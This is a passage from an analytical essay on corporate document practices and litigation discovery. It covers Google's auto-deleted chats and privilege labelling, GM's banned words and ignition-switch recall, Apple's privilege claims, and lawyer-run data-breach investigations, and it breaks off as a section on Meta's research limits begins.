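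Mehta also suggested a reason the government had found so little incriminating material. He contrasted Google's files with those in the older case against Microsoft, where executives had written openly about crushing rivals. He wrote that Google had learned from such cases and had "trained its employees, rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence." Few court rulings come closer to finding that advice on writing worked as intended. But this is one judge's inference from the surviving record, which nobody can compare with the chats Google deleted.

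Before the trial over Google's advertising technology, Judge Leonie Brinkema called the company's preservation practices "absolutely inappropriate and improper". In April 2025, she ruled mostly for the government and wrote that Google's "systemic disregard" of the rules on spoliation, along with its misuse of attorney-client privilege, "may well be sanctionable". Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says* reported that she saw no need to decide whether to sanction Google because the government had won on the evidence available.

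Two of the three judges criticised the deletions severely but imposed no penalty for them. Their reasoning is sensible within a single case, since a plaintiff who has already won does not need an inference. Across many cases, it creates an odd incentive, because a company that deletes its chats and loses anyway faces little extra penalty, and if the missing messages would have decided the case, it may win. Edelman said in mid-2025 that Google had so far faced "no real penalty", which seems slightly too strong given the fees and the jury instruction in the Epic case.

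Those three lawsuits were about contracts, prices and market power. They provide good evidence that Google destroyed potential evidence and that staff knew the setting would do so, but none that Google lost knowledge about a dangerous product. A team discussing a hazard with history off would have lost that conversation just as quickly, and later staff would have had to rely on whatever someone had also written in an email or bug report.

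### Disappearing messages at other companies

Google deleted messages on its own system. Employees can get the same result with outside apps such as Signal, where users can set messages to delete themselves.

In 2017 Richard Jacobs, a former Uber security employee, alleged that the company had used self-deleting messages to keep evidence out of litigation. His allegation surfaced in a trade-secret suit by the self-driving car company Waymo, which settled in February 2018 before the jury reached a verdict. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which had sued Amazon over alleged monopoly practices, told the court that Amazon executives, including its founder, Jeff Bezos, had used Signal's disappearing messages while the agency was investigating. Amazon called the accusation baseless and said it had disclosed its employees' limited use of Signal years earlier. Both allegations arose in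 commercial disputes and did not concern hazards to customers.

Meta has made a similar complaint about a witness against it. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director there who became a child-safety advocate, testified against the company in three trials in 2026 over claims that it had designed its products to be addictive. A week before a fourth trial, in a case brought by 29 states, Meta asked the judge to exclude him, saying he had sent self-deleting Signal messages relevant to its defence despite court orders to preserve them (Swift, 2026, *Meta moves to block 'star' witness Bejar testimony*). Days later the judge decided that he could testify but that the deletions would get more scrutiny (Swift, 2026, *Bejar can testify in Meta trial, US judge says*).

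The dispute shows that individuals, as well as large companies, can delete potential evidence. Béjar also had a duty to preserve it, and if Meta is right, its lawyers lost material they could have used to cross-examine him. Meta would still have its own safety research.

### General Motors' list of words

GM's 2008 slides listed words for engineers to avoid in reports and presentations. The Associated Press' *GM recall investigation reveals banned words* counted 68. News coverage focused on the lurid ones, such as "rolling sarcophagus", "widow-maker" and "Kevorkianesque" (after the assisted-suicide campaigner Jack Kevorkian). The person who wrote the slides later described these as an attempt at humour. But the list also included "safety", "dangerous", "serious", "failure", "problem" and "defect".

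Some of the suggested replacements were improvements. Instead of judging a part in vague terms, an engineer could write that it "broke & separated 10mm", or that a flame grew to 100 millimetres in 15 seconds and went out by itself. Other replacements removed information. "Safety" became "has potential safety implications", "problem" became "issue, condition, matter", and "defect" became "does not perform to design". The last changes the meaning, since a car can perform exactly to its design and be dangerous because of that design.

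GM told its engineers that "defect" could amount to a legal admission. A carmaker that decides one of its vehicles has a safety defect must also notify NHTSA within five working days. Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told the Associated Press that every car company banned "the D-word" because of that duty. GM responded that it wanted factual statements and that flowery language did not help anyone find the root of a problem.

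### The ignition switch

The regulator obtained the slides while investigating a fault in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars. The ignition switch turned too easily, so a knee brushing the key could move it from "run" to "accessory". The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not deploy. An engineer saw a Cobalt stall this way on a GM test track as early as 2004. GM began a recall in February 2014 that eventually covered 2.19 million vehicles in the United States. By then, the company had counted more than 50 crashes and at least 13 deaths caused by the switches, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

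GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why it had taken so long. His report describes how softer wording removed safety information from a 2005 bulletin to dealers. A draft said the cars could "stall". The version that GM sent to dealers and to NHTSA that December said only that a driver might "inadvertently turn off the ignition". The quality manager who drafted the bulletin told Valukas that "stall" was a "hot" word because it might suggest that GM should recall the cars, and others at GM said it might attract the regulator's attention. CNN's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) sets out the passage.

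The people who removed the word knew what they were removing, so dealers and the regulator lost information at that moment, but GM itself did not. On the evidence Valukas collected, they acted out of fear of a recall and of NHTSA, with no mention of plaintiffs' lawyers, so better protection for documents in lawsuits would not have prevented the removal.

Valukas found that a number of GM employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want them to. No witness could name a lawyer who had given that instruction, no lawyer admitted giving it, and no document recorded it. Valukas compared the supposed instruction to an urban myth that employees had passed to one another over the years. For many meetings, GM therefore had no clear record of who attended or what they decided. This is fairly direct testimony that discovery exposure discourages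 note-taking, and it suggests that employees can follow a no-notes rule even if nobody issued one.

It is harder to say how much the missing notes delayed the recall. In his testimony to a Senate committee, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, Valukas (2014) attributed the delay mainly to a misunderstanding. The engineers who investigated the stalls in 2004 and 2005 did not realise that the airbags would fail with the key in "accessory". They classed the fault as a matter of customer convenience and argued in committee after committee about whether a fix was worth the cost. Then in 2006 the engineer who had approved the weak switch approved a stronger one without changing the part number, which misled investigators for years.

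Notes might have helped the engineer who began tracking airbag failures in 2007, since nobody gave him all of GM's earlier work on the stalls. But much of what he lacked was already on paper. CNN reported that a police report from that year, which linked an airbag's failure to deploy in a crash to the ignition being off, sat in GM's files until 2014 without reaching the lawyers and engineers on the airbag cases. Since GM could not find records it already had, it might not have found additional notes either.

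Vocabulary probably did some damage too. The label "customer satisfaction" made the fault seem less urgent, and it spread up through the company. A 2009 presentation to the then chief executive treated the stalling purely as a warranty cost and did not mention airbags, accidents or deaths. ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* relays the Washington Post's argument that such labels got in the way of critical thinking. But the 2008 training can explain only part of this at most, because engineers had misclassified the fault by 2005, the year GM took "stall" out of the bulletin, so the training slides look more like a product of GM's habits than their source.

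Critics thought Valukas had been too kind to GM, which had hired him. In its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, the Center for Auto Safety complained that he had ignored 2,004 death and injury claims on the recalled vehicles that GM itself had reported to NHTSA. It added that stalling alone had led to more than 300 safety recalls, so GM could hardly have thought it harmless. David Friedman, then NHTSA's acting head, also put more weight on what GM knew. In *GM Consent Order Press Conference* (2014), he said that a supplier had told GM by 2009 that the airbags needed the key in "run", and that a GM engineer had described the danger in an email in September 2012. He was more careful about the training, saying that it "could have compounded" GM's problems.

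The disagreement affects what the case can show about documents. If the engineers misunderstood the fault, plainer words and better minutes might have corrected them sooner. If GM's engineers, investigators and lawyers all knew, as Friedman said, then the company had the knowledge in writing and failed to act on it. The later years fit Friedman's account better. GM's outside lawyers warned by 2011 that it might face punitive damages, and a 2013 evaluation warned of a compelling argument that GM had done essentially nothing about the problem for nine years. Senior company lawyers did not pass that evaluation to the general counsel. According to *The 6D effect*, written warnings like these should force action, but they did not do so promptly.

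Litigation eventually supplied the missing information in 2013, when an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took apart two of the switches and found that GM had changed the part. GM took another ten months to order the recall.

### What the consent order required

In May 2014 GM admitted that it had broken the law by failing to report the defect in time, and paid $35 million, the maximum civil penalty for a related series of violations. The settlement order also required GM to train employees in proper documentation and to encourage them to discuss defects and their safety consequences. The training had to "expressly disavow" statements like some of those in the twelve slides on documentation, which included the word list.

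Other terms barred GM from postponing a recall meeting because it had not yet found the precise cause of a defect or a remedy for it, and required it to enforce its policy against retaliation towards employees who reported safety concerns. For a year, GM also had to give NHTSA a monthly list of every safety issue its investigators were considering and meet the regulator each month to go over new dealer bulletins, the kind of document from which the word "stall" had disappeared.

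Most of these obligations lasted no more than three years, but those on training, retaliation and recall meetings have no end date. No term requires anyone to take minutes at a safety meeting.

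## Copying in lawyers to make business documents confidential

Google also trained employees in what to do when they had to put something sensitive in an email. In March 2022, government lawyers asked Judge Mehta, who was hearing the search case, to punish the company for this part of its "Communicate with Care" guidance. The Justice Department's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion to Sanction Google and Compel Disclosure* (2022) describes three steps that Google had taught since at least 2015: adding a lawyer to the email, labeling it as privileged, and asking the lawyer for advice.

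Attorney-client privilege covers legal advice but not business discussion. The government accused Google of teaching employees to disguise business emails as requests for legal advice they didn't want, to make the emails look privileged.

### The slides and the emails

The three steps come from a slide that Google showed new employees in October 2015. According to the speaker notes, anyone "dealing with a sensitive issue" could follow them "to ensure your email communication is privileged". The government's lawyers objected that Google had not told employees to consider whether they needed legal advice at all.

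In December 2016 Google gave similar instructions to staff who negotiated the contracts that helped put its search engine on phones, which were at the centre of the search case. It told them to include the legal department in "any written communication" about those contracts, mark it as privileged and "request guidance". The European Commission had opened an investigation into the same contracts the year before. Google's files also contained a version of the slide dated 5 September 2019, six days after the Justice Department sent its first formal demand for information about Google's search business.

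Many employees followed the steps. In July 2019 a product manager updated two supervisors on negotiations with the phone maker LG and asked for their views. He marked the email as privileged and added "Kate – please advise as needed" for an in-house lawyer, who never replied. Google at first withheld the whole thread, including later messages that two people exchanged after dropping her from it. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, wrote "Attorney Client Privileged" and "Kent pls advice" in an email to Susan Wojcicki, then head of YouTube, about an upcoming press story. Kent Walker, the general counsel, apparently never answered.

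Emails in which employees explained why they wanted a lawyer copied in are more revealing than a lawyer's failure to reply, since she may have seen no legal problem or replied by phone. A director asked in 2019 whether someone could "put a lawyer on this thread and make it ACP", meaning attorney-client privileged. A vice president copied in a lawyer because his message would contain "trigger words", and the lawyer wrote nothing in the 25 or so emails that followed. When one employee asked colleagues to end a discussion, another suggested copying in a lawyer "instead of threadkill", so that they could keep talking in writing.

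The practice was fairly common. The government searched the documents it had received for "please advise" and similar phrases near the first names of five Google lawyers, and found 9,329 matching documents.

### Google's answer

In its opposition, Google (2022) accused the government of misreading three slides from among more than 4.5 million documents. In other presentations, Google had told employees that marking a document as privileged "does not make it so", that no "magic words" would protect it, and that "you can't fake it". In one presentation, it asked staff to imagine their emails in the *New York Times*, as GM had asked its engineers to imagine theirs in a newspaper. Google argued that its advice was standard, and cited American Bar Association publications that recommend labelling requests for legal advice and sending them to few people.

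Google also explained, as context for the slides, that the people at the 2016 session were negotiating contract terms that its lawyers had drafted and would have to approve, so it made sense to keep those lawyers informed. Employees who had attended testified that contracts raise legal questions. Philipp Schindler, the chief business officer, testified that his general practice was to include the legal department when he needed its advice. His own messages fit poorly with that testimony. In November 2020, after the government had sued, he asked a colleague who was not a lawyer to send him a view on a business matter in a "privileged email".

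Google said that employees wrote such messages because laypeople misunderstand privilege. Some employees used "privileged" to mean "confidential", and others thought that copying in a lawyer was enough. Mehta had already remarked that reflexive labelling was not "unusual in corporate America". Pichai's later testimony supports Google's explanation. According to a filing that Edelman quotes, he said that he had marked emails as privileged "just to indicate that they were confidential". But an employee who had learned the three steps at orientation could easily have picked up the misunderstanding there. The slides with the correct rule show that Google's lawyers knew it, but not that the people at the other sessions did.

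Google's strongest argument was that the labels did not determine what the government received. It had trained its reviewers to ignore them, and at times more than a hundred lawyers were checking documents for privilege. But the reviewers initially withheld the LG thread and Pichai's email about the press.

### The emails that lawyers never answered

The government sought every withheld email that included an in-house lawyer who did not reply. Google estimated that there were about 140,000 of these. By 1 March 2022 it had handed over more than 111,000 of them in full, most of them before the government raised any objection. So for roughly four in five of these emails, copying in a lawyer did not keep the contents from the government.

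In June 2021 the government challenged Google's withholding of 81,122 documents on which a lawyer was merely copied in, and Google agreed to review some of them again. Some documents reached government lawyers only after they had questioned the employees concerned under oath. One such email arrived on 11 January 2022, nearly four weeks after the deposition at which they could have asked about it.

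At a hearing that spring, Mehta called the total of 140,000 emails "eye-popping". Google was still withholding about 21,000 of them, according to the ABA Journal's *Google's 'privileged' email labeling, said to prevent lawsuit disclosure, was 'eyebrow raising'*. Mehta ordered Google to give him a random sample of 210 to read privately.

According to *The Sound of "Silent Attorneys"* (2022), by the law firm Proskauer, Google reviewed the 210 emails again and released 26 of them, about 12%. Mehta read the other 184 and was satisfied that about three-quarters were clearly privileged. He needed more context to judge the remaining quarter, but did not think Google had withheld them in bad faith.

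Google had meanwhile released about 5,000 of the other emails, which left roughly 16,000. Mehta reasoned that if 12% of those were also wrongly withheld, the government was still missing about 1,920 documents. He ordered Google to review any of the 16,000 it had not yet reconsidered, as carefully as it had reviewed the sample.

The sample is the best measurement in the case. About two-thirds of the sampled emails were clearly privileged, which weakens the government's argument that a lawyer's silence showed that the request for advice was a pretext. Google's argument that its review was working is also weak, because it gave up nearly a quarter of the 21,000 emails before Mehta ruled. The sample cannot measure how often employees copied in lawyers for show, because Google had already produced most of the emails on which a lawyer stayed silent.

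### Why Mehta did not punish Google

The government asked Mehta to use a court's inherent authority, its general power to protect its own proceedings. At the spring hearing he called the practice "eyebrow raising" but added, "I just don't know what I can do about it." His difficulty was that employees had written the emails and followed the training before the lawsuit, or at least outside it.

Mehta accepted that courts can punish some conduct that takes place before a lawsuit. Proskauer reports that the precedents the government found involved either destroying evidence or interfering with the lawsuit itself, for example by taking records from an employer's server and using them to sue. Mehta thought Google's practice was closer to destroying evidence, but the emails still existed and Google was handing them over. He concluded that none of the cases let him impose a sanction for copying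 in lawyers.

The distinction is reasonable because a judge can still order a company to produce a withheld email, but nobody can produce a deleted one. It also means companies risk little by exaggerating privilege claims. Google had to pay for another review, while the government lost months and the chance to question some witnesses about what they had written.

After the trial, the government again asked for sanctions, both for Google's deletion of chats and for its training of employees to include lawyers on sensitive messages, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*. In his August 2024 ruling, Mehta wrote that he was "taken aback" by how far Google went to avoid leaving a paper trail for regulators and opponents, but he again imposed no sanction.

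### "Fake privilege"

In January 2021, an in-house lawyer at Google told a colleague in a chat that someone had added her to an email for "fake privilege". The email was about a conflict between Google's app store and advertising teams. She used the phrase again in March 2022, the same month Google told Judge Mehta that the government had no evidence of a scheme to make pretextual requests. Both chats became public through the trial in Epic's case against Google, according to *Google Attys' 'Fake Privilege' Comments Cited In Search Suit* (Atkins, 2024).

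The government had not seen them during the search case because the lawyer was not among the employees whose files Google had searched. In February 2024, the government asked Mehta to take note of them.

These chats are better evidence than a lawyer's silence because the lawyer whose presence was supposed to create the privilege called it fake herself. They are still one lawyer's comments about particular emails, and do not show that her superiors approved. Judge Donato, who heard the Epic case, told the parties that Google's destruction of evidence and its "bogus" privilege claims together amounted to a "frontal assault on the administration of justice".

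In the government's case over advertising technology, Google withdrew or reduced its privilege claims on more than 40,000 documents, according to Edelman. The government said this had caused "administrative chaos" and accused Google of having "stretched and weaponized" the privilege. In her April 2025 ruling, Judge Brinkema treated Google's "misuse of the attorney-client privilege" as a fact but declined to sanction the company for it "at this juncture", according to IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google, Judge Finds Search Giant Monopolizes Certain Ad Tech Markets* (2025).

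### Apple's privilege claims

Apple's dispute with Epic gives another measure of how far companies over-claim privilege. In 2021 Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who is also hearing the states' case against Meta, ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to payment options outside its App Store. Apple did so, but charged developers a 27% commission on outside purchases and restricted how the links could look. Epic complained. At a hearing in May 2024 the judge began to suspect that Apple was withholding important information and had invented its justification for use in court, so she ordered it to produce every document about how it had made the decision.

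Apple claimed privilege over tens of thousands of documents. It withdrew 42% of these claims after a magistrate judge objected, according to Best Law Firms' *General Counsel Warn Apple Ruling Threatens Attorney-Client Privilege*. In the Ninth Circuit's opinion on Apple's appeal, *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* (2025), Judge Milan Smith wrote that Apple eventually withdrew or lost most of its privilege claims.

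In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt of court for disobeying her 2021 order. She also condemned its privilege claims as unwarranted delay. In December the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding but sent parts of the sanctions back to her.

On appeal, Apple argued that she should not have relied on documents it considered privileged, and discussed two internal presentations in detail, saying the court order had prompted both. One opened with a screenshot of the order and the other with a list of some of its requirements. But Apple's staff then analysed how different ways of complying would affect revenue, which Smith called "classic business advice regarding business risks". Apple also asked for the looser reading of the primary purpose test, but the Ninth Circuit again saw no need to choose between the readings, because Apple's documents were not a close call.

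The reasoning could easily apply to a safety analysis. If the heater company opened a presentation on curtain fires with a slide about its duty to notify regulators, then spent twenty slides comparing the costs of possible repairs, a court in the Ninth Circuit would probably protect the slide and little else.

The ruling alarmed some company lawyers, and two groups supported Apple on the privilege question in a joint brief, according to 9to5Mac's *Tech groups back Apple in fight over attorney–client privilege limits*. A company deciding how to obey a court order needs to involve lawyers, and it cannot be certain how a judge will later classify the discussion. In this case, though, the privileged passages in the presentations stayed redacted, so the courts were considering only the remaining text.

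Apple's and Google's percentages aren't directly comparable. Apple's 42% covers its privilege claims about one business decision, while Google's 12% comes from emails with a silent lawyer that it was still withholding after it had released most of the others. Neither figure measures bad faith, because even honest reviewers will tend to withhold too much. A reviewer who hands over a privileged email may harm the client, but one who wrongly withholds a business email can usually correct the mistake later.

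Improper privilege claims are also corrected only if someone checks them. In *Affinity Credit Union v. Apple*, a separate lawsuit, the plaintiffs challenged tens of thousands of Apple's privilege entries and wanted a court-appointed expert to review them. The court said it lacked the resources to resolve a dispute on that scale.

### What this means for safety warnings

Like the rulings on deleted chats, this evidence comes from competition cases. It shows that employees copied in lawyers to keep business discussions confidential, and that this delayed opponents and probably kept some documents from them. The unredacted parts of the emails that the Justice Department quoted are about negotiations, revenue and publicity, and none of them warns about a dangerous product.

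Suppose the heater engineer had taken the same steps with her March email, copying in a company lawyer, marking it as privileged and adding "please advise". A judge who read it would probably order the company to produce it, because she wrote it to get a feature fixed. But the customer's lawyers would first have to find its entry in the privilege log and challenge the claim of privilege. The Justice Department had a large legal team and several states on its side, and still needed months to get emails from Google. A lawyer for one homeowner might never try, and would then have to rely on the test logs and the engineer's testimony.

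Inside the company, copying in a lawyer is less harmful than using a self-deleting chat, because the email survives and a colleague can look it up. It may also alert someone who knows when the law requires a recall. However, Google advised employees to send privileged emails only to people who needed to know. That is sound legal advice, since wide circulation can destroy the privilege, but if employees follow it when they report a hazard, the people who redesign the app two years later could miss the warning.

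Google's defence suggests that the steps were not limited to commercial negotiations. Google told Mehta that the 2015 orientation slide came from a section called "Privacy and User Trust", written by its security and privacy staff. The preceding slide covered what new employees should do if they "see a problem" with privacy. By Google's account, then, it taught the three steps to people who might discover that the company was mishandling users' data. Google said it wanted them to get legal advice on a heavily regulated subject, which is a legitimate aim. The government's case was about search contracts, and by March 2022 its lawyers had not asked any witness about the slide.

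## Data-breach investigations run by lawyers

Google's employees copied lawyers into emails about negotiations and publicity. After a data breach, though, lawyers often run the technical investigation itself and decide how much anyone writes down about how the intruders got in.

### The usual sequence

Suppose intruders copy customers' addresses and heating schedules from the server behind the heater company's app. The IT manager rings the emergency number on the company's insurance policy, and a law firm answers. Lawyers who specialise in data breaches often call themselves "breach coaches". The lawyer draws up a three-way contract with the heater company and a forensic firm, whose specialists reconstruct break-ins from server logs and copies of disks. The specialists take their instructions from the lawyer.

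A week later the investigators have worked out that the intruders used an administrator's stolen password, on an account with no second login check. They tell the lawyer by phone. The lawyer may ask for a few slides or a timeline, or for nothing in writing, and then briefs a handful of executives. The engineers who run the server may have joined an early call to explain its settings, but the lawyer asked them to leave before the group discussed what had gone wrong.

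This composite follows the practices that Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) describe in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. They write that lawyers coordinated the response to more than 4,000 incidents in 2018, and that the forensic firm CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

Few of these lawyers are technical experts. Companies call them first largely because attorney-client privilege can cover a consultant who helps a lawyer give legal advice. The classic example is an accountant who explains a client's tax affairs to the lawyer. Work product protection may also apply.

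### Three reports that companies had to hand over

In July 2019 the American bank Capital One confirmed a breach in which a hacker had taken the data of about 100 million customers. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and four days later the bank and the law firm signed an agreement with the forensic firm Mandiant, which would report to Debevoise. But Mandiant had been under contract to the bank since 2015, and the new agreement listed the same services as the old one. Mandiant delivered its report in September, and copies then went to the board, about 50 employees, four regulators and the bank's accountant.

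Customers sued Capital One, and a magistrate judge ordered the bank to produce Mandiant's report. Judge Anthony Trenga of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia upheld the order in June 2020 in *In re Capital One*. He accepted that the bank had expected lawsuits, but to claim work product protection it also had to show that Mandiant would not have written essentially the same report without them, and it could not. The bank had paid Mandiant first from a fund for "business critical" expenses and then from its cybersecurity budget, and only later reclassified the cybersecurity payments as legal expenses.

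Capital One warned that the ruling would push companies either to keep no forensic firm on retainer or to bring in an unfamiliar one after a breach. Trenga replied that companies could protect their lawyers' material by using different vendors, contracts or teams.

Guo Wengui sued his former law firm, Clark Hill, over a 2017 hack that exposed his confidential information. The firm said its usual security vendor had investigated the hack to keep the business running, while a second company, Duff & Phelps, had investigated only to help the firm's lawyers. In *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC* (2021), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found little support for this account. The usual vendor had apparently produced no findings about the cause, and Duff & Phelps seemed to have replaced it two days into the attack. The Duff & Phelps report also contained pages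 of security advice, and Clark Hill had shared it with IT staff and the FBI.

Guo's lawyers had also asked the firm why it thought the attack had happened. The firm refused to answer, arguing that everything it knew had come from its lawyers and their consultants. Boasberg ordered it to answer. If he had accepted the argument, a company could have kept everything it knew about a security failure confidential by learning it through a lawyer.

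The convenience store chain Rutter's received two security alerts on 29 May 2019 and hired a law firm the same day. A day later, the law firm hired the forensic firm Kroll to find out whether anyone had compromised sensitive data. In *In re Rutter's Data Security Breach Litigation* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania held that the work-product doctrine did not protect Kroll's report. It reasoned that a company that did not yet know whether it had suffered a breach could not have believed that a lawsuit would follow. Rutter's vice president of technology had also testified that he was not expecting one. The court rejected the claim of attorney-client privilege too, according to Kennedys' *Another holding that a data breach forensics report is not privileged*, in part because Kroll was to work alongside the company's IT staff to find and fix weaknesses.

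Other companies have kept their reports confidential. Courts protected Target's report in 2015 and Experian's in 2017, and in a 2021 case against the hotel company Marriott, a judge protected a report that included security recommendations. But in the three cases that companies lost, the judges counted it against them that the reports gave advice on repairs and went to the people who would carry them out. Capital One's choice of an investigator it already had on contract also counted against it.

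### What the interviewees described

The exhibits in the Google and General Motors cases became public because an opponent or a regulator obtained them, so they come from companies that were already in trouble. A report that was never written also cannot become an exhibit. Interviews can cover breaches that never reached a court, and the people involved can explain why a document does not exist.

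Between 2020 and 2022, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods held 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and 23 lawyers who handle breaches. The lawyers included people from 70% of the law firms that work with more than two major cyber insurers.

All 23 lawyers said they did not always encourage a written final report, and about half said they normally told the forensic firm not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because the report would have to document all the client's mistakes.

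Many of the lawyers blamed the rulings. One said that about three-quarters of their cases had ended in a written report before *Capital One*, and that at least three-quarters now ended without one. Another said that plaintiffs will fight hard for a report, so it is much easier to tell them there isn't one. Trenga had expected companies to separate their legal and business investigations more carefully. Lawyers did tighten their contracts and hire new forensic firms, as the bank had predicted, but many also stopped relying on privilege and had fewer documents created that would need protection.

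Several lawyers said they were least likely to order a report when the client's security had been very poor or a lawsuit was likely, so the companies with the most to learn often have no report. One lawyer would commission a full report when the intruders had taken no personal data, because then nobody outside the company would ever ask for it.

Lawyers worried particularly about written recommendations. One described telling investigators to leave their nine suggested repairs out of the report, in case the client made only three and one of the other six would have stopped a later attack. Lawyers also edit the reports that do get written. One lawyer's guidelines rule out adjectives and adverbs, and a former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want a report to call a particular server vulnerable.

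Many lawyers thought a spoken briefing was enough. An investigator objected that nobody can read out 7,000 internet addresses for a client to block, and that the person who takes the call may soon leave the company. Investigators also said that a spoken briefing leaves IT managers without a document they could use to argue for a bigger budget, and that lawyers who relay the findings themselves often make mistakes.

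Most of the lawyers limited strategic discussions to a "control group" of key decision-makers, since a judge may treat a report's wide circulation as a sign that it served a business purpose. The Supreme Court rejected this limit as a test for attorney-client privilege in *Upjohn*, but the lawyers have adopted it voluntarily.

Forensic findings are rarely shared more widely. Insurers almost never receive the forensic firm's written material, although they could use it to compare which defences work across many clients. One regulator still asked for reports, though half-heartedly, and said that companies usually had not written any.

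### How far the interviews can be trusted

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They used a note-taker rather than recording the calls, because recording would have made some people uncomfortable or led them to withdraw. They sent every participant a summary and made minor corrections. But the evidence for a change after *Capital One* comes from lawyers' memories, and the study included no interviews with companies' own general counsel. Investigators also have a financial interest, since they sell reports and follow-up work, and some lawyers dismissed their recommendations as marketing.

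The missing reports are well attested, but the harm to security is the interviewees' judgement. The study did not measure that harm or compare later breaches at companies with and without reports. Besides fearing plaintiffs, the lawyers worried that documents might leak, prompt a regulator to investigate or give an insurer grounds to refuse payment.

The interviews showed a much weaker effect on security testing before a breach, which courts rarely treat as privileged. Some lawyers had alarming assessments toned down, and one told a forensic team to leave a terrible assessment in draft. But most interviewees thought companies kept testing, because preventing an attack mattered far more than the risk of creating a damaging document. In this industry, discovery exposure seems mostly to have changed what companies wrote down about the problems they found, rather than stopping them from looking.

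### The case for privilege

Breach lawyers have reasonable arguments for controlling the documents. First guesses about a breach are often wrong. One lawyer recalled a chief executive who immediately concluded that the hackers had come in through the IT director's computer, but timestamps showed that the breach had started earlier. One preliminary report accused a breach victim of "a pervasive culture of non-compliance". Lawyers also prefer to hire a new forensic firm because the company's existing security vendor may play down its own failures.

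In *Privilege Lessons From Clark Hill Cybersecurity Doc Ruling*, Meal, Visser and Cohen (2021) point out that companies have compelling legal reasons to investigate a breach, which makes it harder to treat the investigation as ordinary business. Brown, Toledano and Sainati (2024) argue that lawsuits and regulators are putting pressure on legal privilege and exposing crime victims to more risk. They cite the Securities and Exchange Commission's attempt to get information from Covington & Burling after the law firm suffered a cyberattack.

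Some lawyers also feared that companies would investigate less, and less frankly, without privilege. One called its absence in routine assessments "a disincentive and also a concern for candor". There is little evidence that companies would fail to investigate a breach at all without privilege. Boasberg thought Clark Hill would more likely than not have investigated whatever its legal position, and Rutter's testified that Kroll would have done the same work without any lawsuits. A company with an intruder on its network can hardly decline to investigate, but it can investigate less thoroughly. Investigators said they were wary of suggesting tests the lawyer had not requested, and one thought the rulings had made clients afraid of a good investigation.

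Schwarcz and colleagues agree with many of the lawyers that uncertainty in privilege law does damage, but they also blame the lawyers' response to it. They think lawyers put too much weight on confidentiality, since most breaches never lead to a lawsuit and few of the lawsuits reach discovery. They suspect that law firms that depend on insurers' referrals do this partly to protect their central role. Some interviewees made the same accusation, but interviews with the firms' competitors cannot prove it.

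### One investigation or two

If a single report cannot serve both lawyers and engineers, a company could pay for two, as Target did after its 2013 breach. The payment-card industry requires a certified firm to investigate breaches that involve card data, and Target accepted that plaintiffs could have the results of that investigation. A court protected from discovery a second investigation that Target had run for its lawyers. Squire Patton Boggs' *3 ways to shield cyber reports after Clark Hill breach ruling* (2021) advised companies that needed findings for business reasons to consider the same approach.

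None of the people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed endorsed running two separate investigations as a way to protect confidentiality. Lawyers thought it unnecessary and too expensive. One said that others had misread the Target case, because the card industry's rules had required Target to pay for the first investigation anyway. So breach lawyers seldom choose the arrangement that would best preserve a usable technical record.

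### Proposed reforms and newer rules

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a legal privilege for a company's response to a breach, whether or not a lawyer takes part. Few courts recognise a general privilege for a company's review of its own failings, so the proposal would need legislation. The privilege would cover internal messages among technical staff as well as outside experts' reports, and companies would not lose it by sharing material with insurers, auditors or regulators. It would not cover security work from before the breach, because the interviews gave little sign that fear of disclosure was distorting that work. They also suggest a rule of evidence like the existing one that generally stops plaintiffs from using a repair as proof of earlier fault.

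In exchange, companies would have to disclose more. The most ambitious version would require them, or their technology suppliers, to preserve server logs and disk images automatically, for use by plaintiffs as well as investigators. That would separate the evidence of the breach from the frank discussion of it. For the heater company, the customers' lawyers would get the login records, and the engineers would get a full report with all nine recommendations.

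Existing reporting duties are limited. A 2022 federal law requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as energy and healthcare companies, to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. The reports must describe the weaknesses that intruders exploited and the defences in place, and reporting does not waive privilege. Schwarcz and colleagues objected in 2023 that such laws rely on companies already documenting breaches well. A company that never analysed a breach has no findings to report. Public companies must also disclose serious incidents under Securities and Exchange Commission rules.

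The Ninth Circuit's December 2025 ruling against Apple did not make courts any more willing to protect from discovery documents that mix legal and business purposes, as most breach reports do.

In July 2026, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI systems that act with little human oversight. They expect the response to AI incidents to adopt the breach-coach model, and warn that companies may bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, as has happened in cyber insurance. They want governments to adjust discovery rules so that companies do not gain by burying or destroying incident data. They also suggest that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim.

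Insurers have been slow to insist on forensic reports, partly because they also pay when a policyholder's customers sue, so a report that loses its privilege can cost them money. But they can use payment as leverage. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues about a foreign insurer that refused to pay a claim until it saw the forensic report, and the lawyer and client handed it over.

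## Meta's limits on sensitive research after the 2021 leaks

A company has to investigate a break-in somehow, but nothing comparable forces it to find out whether its product makes teenagers unhappy or lets strangers approach children. It can decide which of those questions its researchers may ask. If it doesn't run a study, it has no record to hand over, but its designers don't get the answer either.

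The best-documented example is Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was called Facebook until October 2021. Meta employed researchers to study the harms of its products, and in 2021 a former employee leaked their work.

### The leaks and Zuckerberg's emails

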